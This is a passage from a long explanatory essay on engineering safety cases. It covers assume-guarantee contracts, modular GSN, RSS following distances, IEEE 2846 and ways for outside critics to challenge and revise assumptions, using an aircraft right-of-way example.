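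2. In the second second, both aircraft have followed the rule so far, so both follow it again.
3. The same reasoning applies to each later second, so both follow the rule throughout.

Each party still relies on the other, but the argument is no longer circular, because it always leads back to the start of the encounter. Whalen (2012) presents a general version, adapted from the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan, for proving properties of aircraft software. Each guarantee may rely on the others having held through the previous step. In Whalen's example, two flight guidance systems send data to an autopilot. Because the data flow in one direction, engineers can prove the guidance systems' guarantees first and use them to prove the autopilot's. Where data flow in a circle, an engineer has to choose where to break the circle.

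This method fails for promises without a deadline. If each crew promises to turn at some point provided that the other does, both can wait forever without either breaking its promise at any particular second. The operators also can't rely on each other's future conduct. X's crew can respond to a turn that Y has begun, but a promise to hold course "if Y is going to give way" makes the reasoning circular again.

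Even a sound proof shows only what follows if both operators keep their promises. It doesn't cover the rest of the encounter once one crew breaks the rule, because the other crew is then free to do anything.

### Promises for when the other side has failed

An aircraft's engine controller and its thrust reverser rely on each other. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, asks whether engineers could certify the software for each separately, using assumptions about the other. Rushby warns that such reasoning is circular and may be unsound unless engineers do it carefully. A proof of correct operation may also assume that everything else works, but certification has to consider what happens when something else has failed.

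Rushby therefore divides each contract into normal and abnormal parts, arranged in levels. Applied to X, the levels might be:

| Level | What X's operator assumes about Y | What it guarantees about X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | Y follows the right-of-way rule | X follows it too |
| 1 | Y fails to give way but keeps its course and speed | X turns away in time to miss Y |
| 2 | Y manoeuvres unpredictably | X's crew takes the best avoiding action it can, with no promise that it will work |

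A failure on one side must not cause a series of worse failures, which Rushby calls a domino effect. If Y drops to level 1, X may drop to level 1 as well, but X's evasive turn must not startle Y's crew into swerving, which would put both aircraft at level 2. Rushby requires a component to deliver a given level or better whenever its own faults are at that level and its neighbours deliver that level or better.

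Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. If X's crew waited for Y to acknowledge a radio call before turning, a broken radio on Y would stop X from turning.

None of this helps if a failure affects the other party in a way that the contract doesn't mention. Rushby gives the example of Concorde's tyres. Engineers would normally consider how the tyres carry weight and give off heat, but a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. For programs that share hardware, Rushby wants the underlying system to enforce partitioning, so that one program can't damage another's data or take its computing time. Nothing partitions the air between X and Y, so Y's wake could upset X even if Y kept every promise about its course.

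### What a module publishes

Organisations exchange safety cases, though seldom formal proofs. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, describes the British railway regulations of 2000, under which each company that ran the track, the trains or the stations submitted its own safety case. A train operator's case inevitably made assumptions about the track, and a station operator's case about the trains. Kelly warns of safety objectives "falling down the cracks" when each side assumes the other is dealing with them.

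Modular GSN lets each organisation keep its argument in a separate module and publish an interface to it. SCSC expects the interface to list:

- the goals that the module supports and offers to others;
- the goals for which it needs support from elsewhere;
- the context elements, assumptions and justifications that apply to these goals;
- the evidence and context that other modules may cite;
- every reference that the module makes to another module.

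This is close to an assume-guarantee contract. The goals offered are guarantees, while the goals that need support and the conditions on them are assumptions.

The interface has to include every contextual element in scope for a goal, including any that are far from it in the diagram, because goals inherit context and assumptions from higher in the argument. Suppose Y belongs to a flying school whose argument has the context "An instructor is on board" near the top. The goal "Y gives way to aircraft on its right" appears several levels down, with no context beside it. If the school published only that goal and the elements next to it, X's operator would think the promise also covered students flying alone.

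A complete list is especially important because the recipient may not see the rest of the argument. SCSC allows module owners to hide the rest, for instance to protect commercial secrets or keep a large argument readable. They can also publish a shorter interface for a particular reader, but it should still include all the conditions related to each goal it contains.

### Away goals and contract modules

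The simplest link between two modules is an away goal. X's operator could put the school's goal into its own diagram, repeating the exact wording and naming the module that contains the supporting argument. X's operator can't develop the goal further, since the argument for it belongs to the school. By drawing the link, the operator also asserts that the conditions on the school's goal are consistent with those on its own. An away goal ties X's argument to this supplier, so if Y's owner sells the aircraft, X's operator has to edit its diagram.

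A contract module avoids this by sitting between the other two modules. X's operator marks its goal "Y gives way when X is on its right" as one that a contract will support. The contract module repeats that goal at the top and the school's goal below it, along with the conditions on both, and adds a strategy between them if the connection needs explaining. Another goal beside the strategy is the claim that the school's goal holds in a context consistent with what X's operator needs, which a separate argument supports. If another company takes over Y, only the contract module has to change.

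Whoever writes the contract has to check that the goals match, that their contexts are compatible, that every element cited exists in a published interface, and that the support is sufficient. In an example from SCSC, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the other guarantees it only from Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid even if the evidence for the weekdays is excellent. The flying school would cause the same problem if its instructors flew only on weekdays and X flew every day.

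In this example, the test for refinement is better than asking whether the two contexts are "consistent", because it requires the supporting side to assume no more than the other side's context provides. A seven-day context and a weekday context don't contradict each other, since both are satisfied on a Wednesday, but the school's promise doesn't cover all the days on which X's operator needs it.

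### The avionics group's experience

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies including BAE Systems and General Dynamics UK, tried an earlier version of modular GSN on an aircraft system, with MOD funding in 2006. Kelly had proposed that version in 2001. It recorded contracts in tables, with columns for the goal that needed support, the goal that provided it and the modules they came from. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, report what went wrong:

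| Way of recording the link | Trouble in practice |
|---|---|
| Leave the goal undeveloped | Readers can't distinguish a goal that awaits another module from one that the author hasn't finished |
| Point to the supporting module | The author has to choose the supplier in advance, and replacing it means editing the argument |
| Fill in a contract table | The table has no place for the reasoning that connects the two goals, and readers of the diagram can't see it |

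The group proposed the contract module and the mark for a goal that a contract will support. Version 3 of the GSN standard includes both, although SCSC still accepts a table when the goals match closely.

The group also had to decide how many goals each module should make public. Having fewer public goals makes it easier to work out whom a change affects, but harder for other projects to reuse the module. The group recommended that only a module's owner be able to make a goal public or private, and suggested marking the public goals that nobody uses in a particular safety case.

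Matching the contexts was harder. In the group's example, several programs share a computer, and their safety case requires the computer to prevent unwanted communication between them. The computer's safety case offers a goal about partitioning, but the context of that goal may refer to operating system modes that the programs' developers have never heard of. Kelly had asked for the contexts to be consistent. A direct match would be the simplest way to show this, but Fenn and colleagues considered it unrealistic for modules from different teams. They asked instead for an argument that the partitioning goal satisfies the programs' goal within the programs' context, and that all the conditions can be true together.

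They also found that an element below the partitioning goal restricted the argument to two partitions, p and q. GSN context doesn't apply upwards, so an interface with only the inherited context would omit this restriction, and the group wanted the contract to include it. It would be better still for the computer's supplier to narrow its public goal to those two partitions, because that is all its argument supports.

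The group described contract modules while it was still trying them out, and it called context compatibility a complex issue that needed further work. SCSC's later guidance also says it is extremely difficult to know which contextual information to record for a complex system. Its example is evidence from a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the real one, a difference that both sides might not think to mention.

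### A following distance as a contract

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated vehicles that converts an assumption about another driver into a distance in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. RSS is therefore designed so that a car never causes a collision and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

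One rule is not to hit the car in front. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

*d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates by at most a during that time, and then brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 3 m/s² and b_min at 6 m/s², the terms are:

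| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | How far the rear car travels at its original speed before it responds | 15.0 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | The extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) | Its braking distance from its new speed of 31.5 m/s | 82.7 m |
| v_f² / (2·b_max) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 56.3 m if b_max is 8 m/s², 45.0 m if it is 10 m/s² |

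The safe distance is about 41.8 metres if the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² and about 53.1 metres if it brakes at up to 10 m/s².

The first three terms describe the rear car, which its developer can test, and only b_max describes the car ahead. The formula is therefore a contract under which the rear car won't hit the car ahead if that car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. Raising b_max from 8 to 10 refines this contract, since the developer assumes less and guarantees the same, but the rear car must then keep an extra 11.3 metres of distance.

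If the developer chooses 8 and the car ahead brakes at 10, the cars can collide. In the worst case the formula allows, the rear car hits the stationary car in front at about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h). If the developer instead assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, b_max would be infinite, the last term would disappear and the safe distance would be about 98 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and argue that regulators should set reasonable values.

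The proof follows the cars through time, like the one for X and Y. Before a collision can happen, the gap must become smaller than d. The rear car then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. Because d is long enough for this response and braking, the rear car always reaches the next safe moment, or stops, without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves this rule for following another car in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion.

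Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement and prove that there are no collisions on a road with parallel lanes if every car responds properly. The proof depends on each car always being able to perform all its duties at once. If a rule also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, that car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

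RSS also has an abnormal level in Rushby's sense. If another car doesn't respond properly, the automated car must take evasive action when it can do so without causing another accident. It plans this action by predicting that the other car will continue its current behaviour, which is an assumption about that driver.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as mainly a way to break safety down into concrete conditions that people can check. Like any decomposition, it leaves open who chose the assumptions, since a theorem prover cannot determine, for example, how hard the car ahead will brake.

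### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to state

IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846 in April 2022 to deal with such assumptions about other road users. The standard lists common driving situations and, for each one, the quantities that a developer has to consider. An overview from IEEE (2022) includes these:

| Situation | What the developer has to bound |
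|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | How hard they may brake |
| Driving beside someone | How fast they may move sideways, how quickly they may accelerate sideways and how long they take to respond |
| Approaching a pedestrian who is crossing | How fast the pedestrian may move, how quickly they may change direction and how long they take to respond |
| Approaching a junction with a blocked view | How quickly a hidden road user may accelerate, brake or change direction |

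The bounds are symbols such as b_max, and developers have to choose their values. These values should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Illegal behaviour can meet this definition, and one of the situations includes a pedestrian who crosses against the signal. But the definition sets no threshold for a "credible" rate, so two developers could follow the standard and choose very different bounds.

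The choice of limit can matter a great deal. IEEE's overview lists top speeds from earlier research: 1.8 m/s for walking pedestrians, 4.6 m/s for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and 12.4 m/s for someone running. A pedestrian 5 metres from a car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds at the walking speed, 1.1 seconds at the crossing speed and 0.4 seconds at the running speed. The running speed is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. If a developer assumed it for everyone on the pavement, its car would hardly move in a city.

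IEEE's working group says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction. A car could therefore assume the right walking speed and still hit a pedestrian its cameras missed. A companion document, IEEE 3321, recommends ways to choose the values, check them and update them as a situation develops.

The original standard is still active, and an amendment, 2846a, adds more situations and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. IEEE 3321 came out in April 2025.

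### Who answers for a pedestrian?

X's operator can ask the flying school to support A1 and hold it to the contract afterwards, but a developer of automated cars cannot make such an agreement with pedestrians. When engineers combine contracts, one party's guarantee can replace another's assumption, but no supplier can guarantee that "pedestrians here move at no more than 4.6 m/s", so this remains an assumption of the whole system.

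The pedestrian can't sensibly answer for it, just as Y's crew couldn't answer for A1. A five-year-old who runs into the road doesn't know that a company has chosen a number for how fast children run.

A regulator could set the value on the other party's behalf, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose for the parameters of RSS. IEEE's overview mentions a German rule that lets developers assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A public rule helps because outsiders can object to it and companies can't compete by assuming less cautious values. But it only determines what a developer is allowed to assume, and the car ahead may still brake harder. Similarly, FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react quickly, but that didn't ensure that they would.

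German law puts much of the burden on manufacturers. The ordinance on vehicles with autonomous driving functions, published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, requires the manufacturer to analyse the hazards and demonstrate safety to the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The vehicle must avoid collisions with other road users and uninvolved third parties if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone else. It must also react appropriately to sudden and unexpected events. If a car failed to brake for a visible pedestrian, the manufacturer could hardly defend it by saying that the pedestrian had moved faster than its model assumed.

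A developer can take responsibility for what it assumes about strangers by giving reasons for the value it chose, publishing the value where others can object, checking it against what people do, and changing the car's behaviour when the value turns out to be wrong. None of this requires the pedestrian's agreement, and it doesn't have to mean paying for every accident. The strongest objection to making developers responsible is that no one can foresee everything a stranger might do, so a developer that had to prevent every possible collision would have to keep its cars off the road. But a developer can take these steps without foreseeing everything.

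The regulator should be accountable for accepting the value, and someone should represent the people it describes. The eight voting members that IEEE's working group listed in May 2026 were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Government agencies attended occasionally as observers, and no pedestrians' organisation was on the list. The companies have the expertise, but they also benefit if cars can drive faster and closer to people.

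Developers are also best placed to discover a mistaken assumption. Their cars measure how pedestrians move on every trip, so a company can find out before anyone is hurt that people on a particular street run faster than it assumed.

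## How can someone other than the author challenge a decomposition?

A developer that checks its own assumptions will look where it expects to find mistakes, and other people may know where else to look. For instance, an instructor at the gliding club near X's route may know that gliders cross the route every weekend and have priority over X. In that case A1, the assumption that Y follows the same rule as X, is false on some flights. For this knowledge to reach the safety argument, the instructor needs somewhere to submit the objection and someone who has to reply to it.

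### What a critic needs besides a legible diagram

A decomposition is contestable only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The critic can see the disputed part of the argument.
2. The critic can point to a particular statement or step, such as A1.
3. The critic gives grounds that others can check, such as the gliding club's flight logs.
4. Someone responsible for the argument has to answer, with reasons.
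5. The answer can change the argument or stop the flights.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The FAA lacked access because it never received Boeing's coordination sheets. Ariane's reviewers had plenty of documents but no clear statement about horizontal bias to object to. A company that replies to every critic and never changes anything fulfils the duty to answer, but its decisions are not contestable.

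A notation can help a challenger identify which part of the argument they dispute and state their grounds. Law, contracts and the organisation determine whether the challenger can see the argument, whether anyone has a duty to answer, and who has the power to change it.

### The Challenges arrow and the defeated mark

The core elements of GSN let an author support a claim but provide no way to oppose one. Version 3 adds a *dialectic extension*, named after the practice of testing a position through argument and counter-argument. It consists of one new arrow and one new mark.

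A critic challenges part of a decomposition by drawing a Challenges arrow, a dashed line with an open head, from their own element to the target. The critic's element can be a goal, which states an opposing claim, or a solution, which refers directly to opposing evidence. According to SCSC, a challenge that uses a goal is complete only when the critic has supported that goal with an argument and evidence. The target can be any element or arrow. A cross drawn over the target marks it as defeated, or no longer valid.

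Critics need to be able to challenge arrows because evidence can be sound without supporting the claim above it. For example, the crew check records in Sn2 might be accurate but come from a different type of aircraft. The critic should then challenge the arrow between G3 and Sn2, not Sn2 itself. SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge the evidence by mistake, which leaves readers unsure what the defeat means for the rest of the argument.

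When an operator asserts that G2 and G3 *together* establish G1, no single arrow represents that assertion. Crossing out the arrow to G2 would suggest that only G2 was at fault. A critic who thinks the subgoals are insufficient therefore has to challenge the strategy, S1. If the author hasn't drawn a strategy, somebody has to insert one first. Leaving out strategies makes a diagram smaller, but an outside critic may have no right to add one and so couldn't challenge the inference in the diagram.

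The operator can dispute a challenge in the same way, by challenging the critic's claim, the evidence for it or the Challenges arrow itself. If this succeeds, the cross moves to the critic's side and the original target becomes valid again.

SCSC lets organisations choose their own procedure. In its example procedure, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the author then has to restore the target. A hostile critic could therefore quickly defeat an entire case. SCSC also allows a procedure in which a challenge only raises a doubt for people to resolve later, but without a deadline, an author could leave a good objection pending for years.

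Somebody also has to decide how far a defeat spreads through the argument. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and asks for the reasons to be recorded. In one of its examples, a goal is supported by subgoals about the product, the development process and experience in the field. Counter-evidence defeats the subgoal about field experience, but SCSC still treats the parent goal as valid, with weaker support. Keeping the parent goal is reasonable when each subgoal supports it independently. It would be wrong for G1, because without G3 nothing in the argument covers a Y on X's left.

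### Three challenges to the collision argument

The instructor first challenges A1 by adding the club's flight logs as counter-evidence, with a Challenges arrow from the logs to A1. The operator replies that the logs are genuine but that gliders stay below 3,000 feet, while X crosses the area at 6,000. The operator is challenging the arrow, because he accepts the logs but denies that they bear on A1. The instructor then produces altitude recordings of gliders at 6,000 feet on three days last spring. These defeat the operator's reply, so A1 is crossed out again.

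The operator may still never hit a glider, but S1 no longer establishes G1. The challenge does not affect the evidence that X's crews give way and hold course when they should.

The operator could state A1 without support because it is an assumption, but the instructor had to find logs and altitude recordings to dispute it. A fairer procedure would let a critic with plausible grounds require the operator to produce evidence for the assumption.

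A member of the cabin crew challenges C1, the limit to daytime visual flight, by citing a departure after sunset on next month's schedule. The effect of the challenge depends on what the operator meant by C1. If the operator meant it as a limit on the argument's scope, C1 still holds, and only the night flight lacks an argument. If the operator meant that X is used only for daytime visual flight, C1 is false, and every element below G1 inherits a false condition.

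The critic might also mean that a daytime limit is unsuitable for an operator that flies at night. In that case, the challenge belongs on the arrow between G1 and C1, where an author could also have placed an assurance claim point to defend the limit.

A retired pilot can challenge S1 without any records by describing a case in which X catches up with a slower Y directly ahead. Y's crew saw X earlier, during a turn, so each crew has seen the other. But Y is on neither side of X, so G2 and G3 require nothing of X's crew. Both subgoals and all the assumptions can therefore be true even if X flies into Y from behind.

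The operator could reply that an aircraft catching up with another on the same track is not "converging" with it. That would save S1 by narrowing G1, so the operator would have to add the exclusion as context, where other people could object to it.

| Target | Grounds | If the challenge succeeds | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Recordings of gliders at X's level | S1 no longer establishes G1 | The evidence about X's own crews |
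| C1 | A night flight on the schedule | The night flight has no argument, or everything below G1 rests on a false condition | The daytime argument, if C1 only limits the scope |
| S1 | A possible encounter with Y dead ahead | More evidence for G2 and G3 cannot rescue G1 | Both subgoals and all the assumptions |

### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

The dialectic extension works on one element or arrow at a time. Armstrong and Paynter proposed a broader method in *The Deconstruction of Safety Arguments through Adversarial Counter-argument* (2004). It borrows from literary theory and sets an opposing argument against the original. For X, the opposing argument might be that X will hit Y. A critic who works backwards from a collision need not accept the division into left and right, and might think of the aircraft dead ahead sooner than someone checking S1 line by line. But someone then has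 to work out which of the operator's statements the opposing argument contradicts.

Eliminative argumentation puts the doubts into the safety case itself. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed it from an idea of Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. In this method, authors write down *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument, and confidence grows as they eliminate them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack:

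| Type | Attacks | Example for X |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | G2 is false, because two crews failed to give way last year |
| Undermining | Evidence | Sn2 is unreliable, because instructors tested crews they had trained themselves |
| Undercutting | An inference | G2 and G3 are not enough, because Y may be dead ahead |

SCSC uses "rebut" and "undercut" differently. In its dialectic extension, a supported counter-argument "rebuts" and a piece of counter-evidence "undercuts", whatever the target. SCSC acknowledges that another part of its standard uses the terms differently and plans to resolve the inconsistency in the next version. Until then, critics can avoid confusion by stating what they are challenging.

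Outsiders have applied this method to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how three engineers from a Canadian safety firm and one doctoral student built a case for the system that protects the collider from its own particle beams. The team used eight papers and four technical reports, all public. The case had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters, and took about 92 working days.

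Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the defeaters. They confirmed all 102 that the team had considered relevant, and found that two of the three it had dismissed were relevant too. They also turned three of the team's claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. After the review, ten confirmed defeaters remained that the public documents did not address in detail.

The experts also changed the case by reclassifying 27 defeaters, mostly because they could explain safeguards that the team had not found in the documents. An outside critic may not be able to tell whether a risk has been overlooked or was dealt with in a document they haven't seen.

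Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 94% of the relevant defeaters. That figure covers only the doubts that the team or the CERN experts thought of, so it doesn't measure how many both missed. The team wasn't entirely new to the system either, because its firm had audited parts of it between 2009 and 2012.

### Doubts that keep a case open

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of building safety cases, based on Claims-Argument-Evidence. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires a finished case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to use the system.

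A critic can begin with nothing more than a note that something seems wrong. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat such a note as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Under their rules, every claim is true, false or *unsupported*, and a defeater has these effects:

- If an investigation refutes the defeater, the case stands as if the defeater were absent.
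- If an investigation confirms it, the claim it affects becomes unsupported.
- If nobody has investigated it, the claim it affects also becomes unsupported.

An unsupported claim makes every claim above it unsupported, so even a vague doubt prevents the author from closing the case. The notation therefore comes close to requiring the author to answer doubts, which helps critics who lack the evidence for a full challenge under GSN.

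Under the rules, a claim can still be true when one of its subclaims is false. If Y breaks the rule, the argument for G1 fails, but the two aircraft may still miss each other. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it would be a fallacy, denying the antecedent, to conclude that a claim is false because a subclaim is, since "if A then B" and "not A" do not imply "not B".

When the developer and the evaluator disagree about a defeater, each can build an argument for its own side. The case can also keep refuted defeaters as commentary, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the earlier answer.

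Authors can still close a case without removing every doubt, by accepting some as *residual*. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these by risk, which is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its cost. Developers must eliminate or reduce any doubt whose risk is significant by itself. They monitor minor doubts, which could add up to an unacceptable risk, and can accept negligible ones. For a claim C, the probability that C is false is bounded by:

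*P(not C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)*

The terms on the right are the total probabilities of doubts about whether the argument covers every possibility, about the evidence, and about the reasoning steps. Twenty residual doubts, each with a probability of one in a thousand, could therefore leave up to a 2% chance that the claim is false. The bound holds only if the authors have identified every residual doubt, and an outside critic might dispute that they have.

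Two of these provisions let authors dismiss doubts too easily. An author can label an awkward doubt as minor, so someone else should check the label. Bloomfield and Rushby also let an author answer a defeater about a missing assumption by adding that assumption, "possibly" with evidence. For example, the operator of X could answer the retired pilot by adding the assumption "Y is never dead ahead", which would make the split valid again without making X's crew any safer.

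### Doubts proposed by language models

Thinking of defeaters takes time and expertise, and authors may overlook weaknesses in their own work. Researchers have therefore used language models to propose defeaters for people to review.

Viger, Murphy and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for the collider and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Each defeater had to state what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered. The cases' developers confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or errors, so they read roughly three others for each one they confirmed.

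Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, adds that about 52% were specific on all three points and about 5% were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing their own cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters in that study came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners.

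Viger argues that a model's mistakes are relatively harmless here, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than unjustified confidence. But every false defeater takes a reviewer's time, and a safety team that has worked through a hundred model-generated defeaters may feel it has searched thoroughly enough.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works and concluded that the studies had not shown LLM tools to be effective. Six tested whether a model could reproduce human-written arguments or defeaters, often from published papers that the model might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman also suggested comparing the tools with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters, and studying how well people supervise the tools.

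The quality of a defeater is difficult to measure. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined the scores that two reviewers had given to the GPT-4 defeaters. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. For the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, compared with about 57% expected by chance.

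Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on defeaters the two reviewers had agreed about and tested it mainly on ones they had disagreed about. They report that its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.84 against the two reviewers' scores taken together, but between 0.43 and 0.69 against either reviewer alone. The classifier gave top marks to the reasons in 40 of 42 disputed cruise control defeaters, while one reviewer had given top marks to 27 and the other to 22, so using it as a filter would remove few false alarms.

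GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 25% is no guide to what current models can do. Stronger models may well propose better defeaters, but someone still has to decide which are right, and the experts in these studies often disagreed.

A fuller record of each challenge might help them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 items that such a record should contain, derived from a review of 46 papers. They include who raised the doubt and their expertise, the assumptions behind it, the conditions in which it applies, the replies and the outcome. A challenge has contextual assumptions too. The instructor's, for example, depends on the altitude recordings being accurate. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but not yet tested them with users. A company shouldn't require all 16 items before considering an objection, because few people outside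 the industry could supply them.

### Who gets to see the argument?

Regulators are in the strongest position to challenge a decomposition because they can usually demand documents and refuse approval until the developer gives a satisfactory answer. But they may lack the time to ask, as in the case of the 737 MAX. An independent assessor may have more time but often works under a contract with the developer, which can limit who the assessor may share findings with.

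Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to finish with a written "sentencing statement". In it, the evaluators judge the system adequately safe or unsafe, or find the case insufficient to decide. They also state which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong, so that other people can challenge the evaluation itself.

People exposed to the risk but without an official role usually see much less. British offshore operators must consult workers' safety representatives when they prepare or revise a safety case. Under the European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, members of the public can ask for the safety report of a high-hazard chemical site. If the operator has confidential parts withheld, the public receives an amended report, such as a non-technical summary. That summary must describe the major hazards and their possible effects, but a reader who wants to challenge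 a decomposition also needs to see the assumptions behind it.

Confidentiality also limits what researchers can learn. Viger and colleagues chose the collider partly because its documents were public, while many companies have strict non-disclosure policies.

Modular GSN offers a compromise by letting an organisation publish an interface and hide the argument behind it. But if the operator published only G1 and its interface, readers would see C1 and C2, which are beside G1, but not S1 or A1. The cabin crew member could still object to the daytime limit, but the gliding instructor and the retired pilot could not see what they would object to.

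The operator could publish A1 separately without revealing much. "Y follows the same rule as X" contains no trade secrets, and outsiders are best able to correct assumptions about themselves. But not every assumption is safe to publish. If a company published exactly how its cars respond to pedestrians, for example, some people might step into the road to stop them. The company could instead show the figures to a regulator and a pedestrians' organisation in confidence.

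### Can lay critics use a diagram?

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, has tried to make such arguments easier to read. Its Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform uses a simplified version of GSN for claims such as "our system is explainable to users". The institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* describes the resulting cases as less expressive but "(hopefully) easier to understand".

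The platform has elements for claims, strategies, evidence and context, but no separate ones for assumptions or justifications. Its links can show only support or context. A patient who read a hospital's argument and disagreed with it would therefore have to object somewhere other than in the diagram's links. This simplification makes the argument easier to read, but it also removes part of what a critic would need to contest it.

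One objection to any such notation is that it excludes the people whose knowledge matters most. The gliding instructor knows about gliders but doesn't know what parallelograms and hollow arrowheads mean, and might not realise that a short sentence in an oval supports the whole argument. Prose is more familiar, but it can hide assumptions that a reader might want to challenge. If an author writes "having regard to the applicable rules of the air" in the middle of a long paragraph, readers can easily miss that this phrase contains A1.

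The objection is right about who can read a diagram unaided, but it doesn't justify going back to prose alone. The operator can keep the diagram and turn each important assumption into a question for the people it concerns. For A1, it could ask the gliding club, "We expect other aircraft to give way when we are on their right. When would yours not do so?" The instructor can answer in ordinary words, and someone independent of the operator can add the answer to the diagram as a challenge.

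The instructor should then be able to check which part of the argument the challenge was recorded against. If the translator records "gliders fly here" as a challenge to the simulations in Sn1, the operator can answer it by adding a few gliders to the simulator and leave A1 unchanged.

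## How is a failed assumption noticed, and how is the argument then revised?

An assumption can fail without anyone raising an objection. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give the example of an alarm in British train cabs that warns drivers about signals at danger. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers notice the alarm and act on it. If the alarm sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The assumption is then false even though the equipment hasn't changed, and an engineer who inspected the equipment would find nothing wrong.

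Kelly and McDermid consider revision almost inevitable, because the first safety case has to rely on predictions about how the system and its operators will behave. Regulators add requirements after accidents, engineers redesign parts, owners run plants for longer than planned, and failure records contradict earlier estimates. Changes in people's habits are especially hard to notice because they produce no paperwork.

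An argument that needs updating after the system enters service was sometimes invalid to begin with, but A1 could hold for ten years and then fail because a new kind of aircraft arrives. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a more traditional attitude, which treats every such argument as invalid from the start. This attitude discourages people from proposing revisions, since each proposal looks like an admission of error.

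### Deciding what to watch

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, applies Dewar's planning method to engineering. A *leading indicator* is a sign, observable before an accident, that a safety-related assumption has failed or is becoming weaker. For each indicator, the organisation records:

- the assumption it concerns;
- how someone will check it;
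- when they will check it;
- what they will do if the assumption no longer holds.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants organisations to decide in advance what they will do if an assumption fails, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. Signposts deal with changes that planners foresaw, while routine checks of the assumptions are meant to find the others.

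Like Dewar, Leveson asks whether an assumption *could* fail rather than how likely it is to fail, because estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. The assumed rate of battery failures on the Boeing 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

While taking part in the certification of TCAS, the collision avoidance system involved at Überlingen, Leveson wrote down the assumptions behind its design. One was that air traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would not exceed that for the next 20 years. This assumption is easy to monitor because it includes a number and an end date. Another was that the other aircraft would not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the one TCAS recommends. Leveson points out that uncrewed aircraft could violate this assumption.

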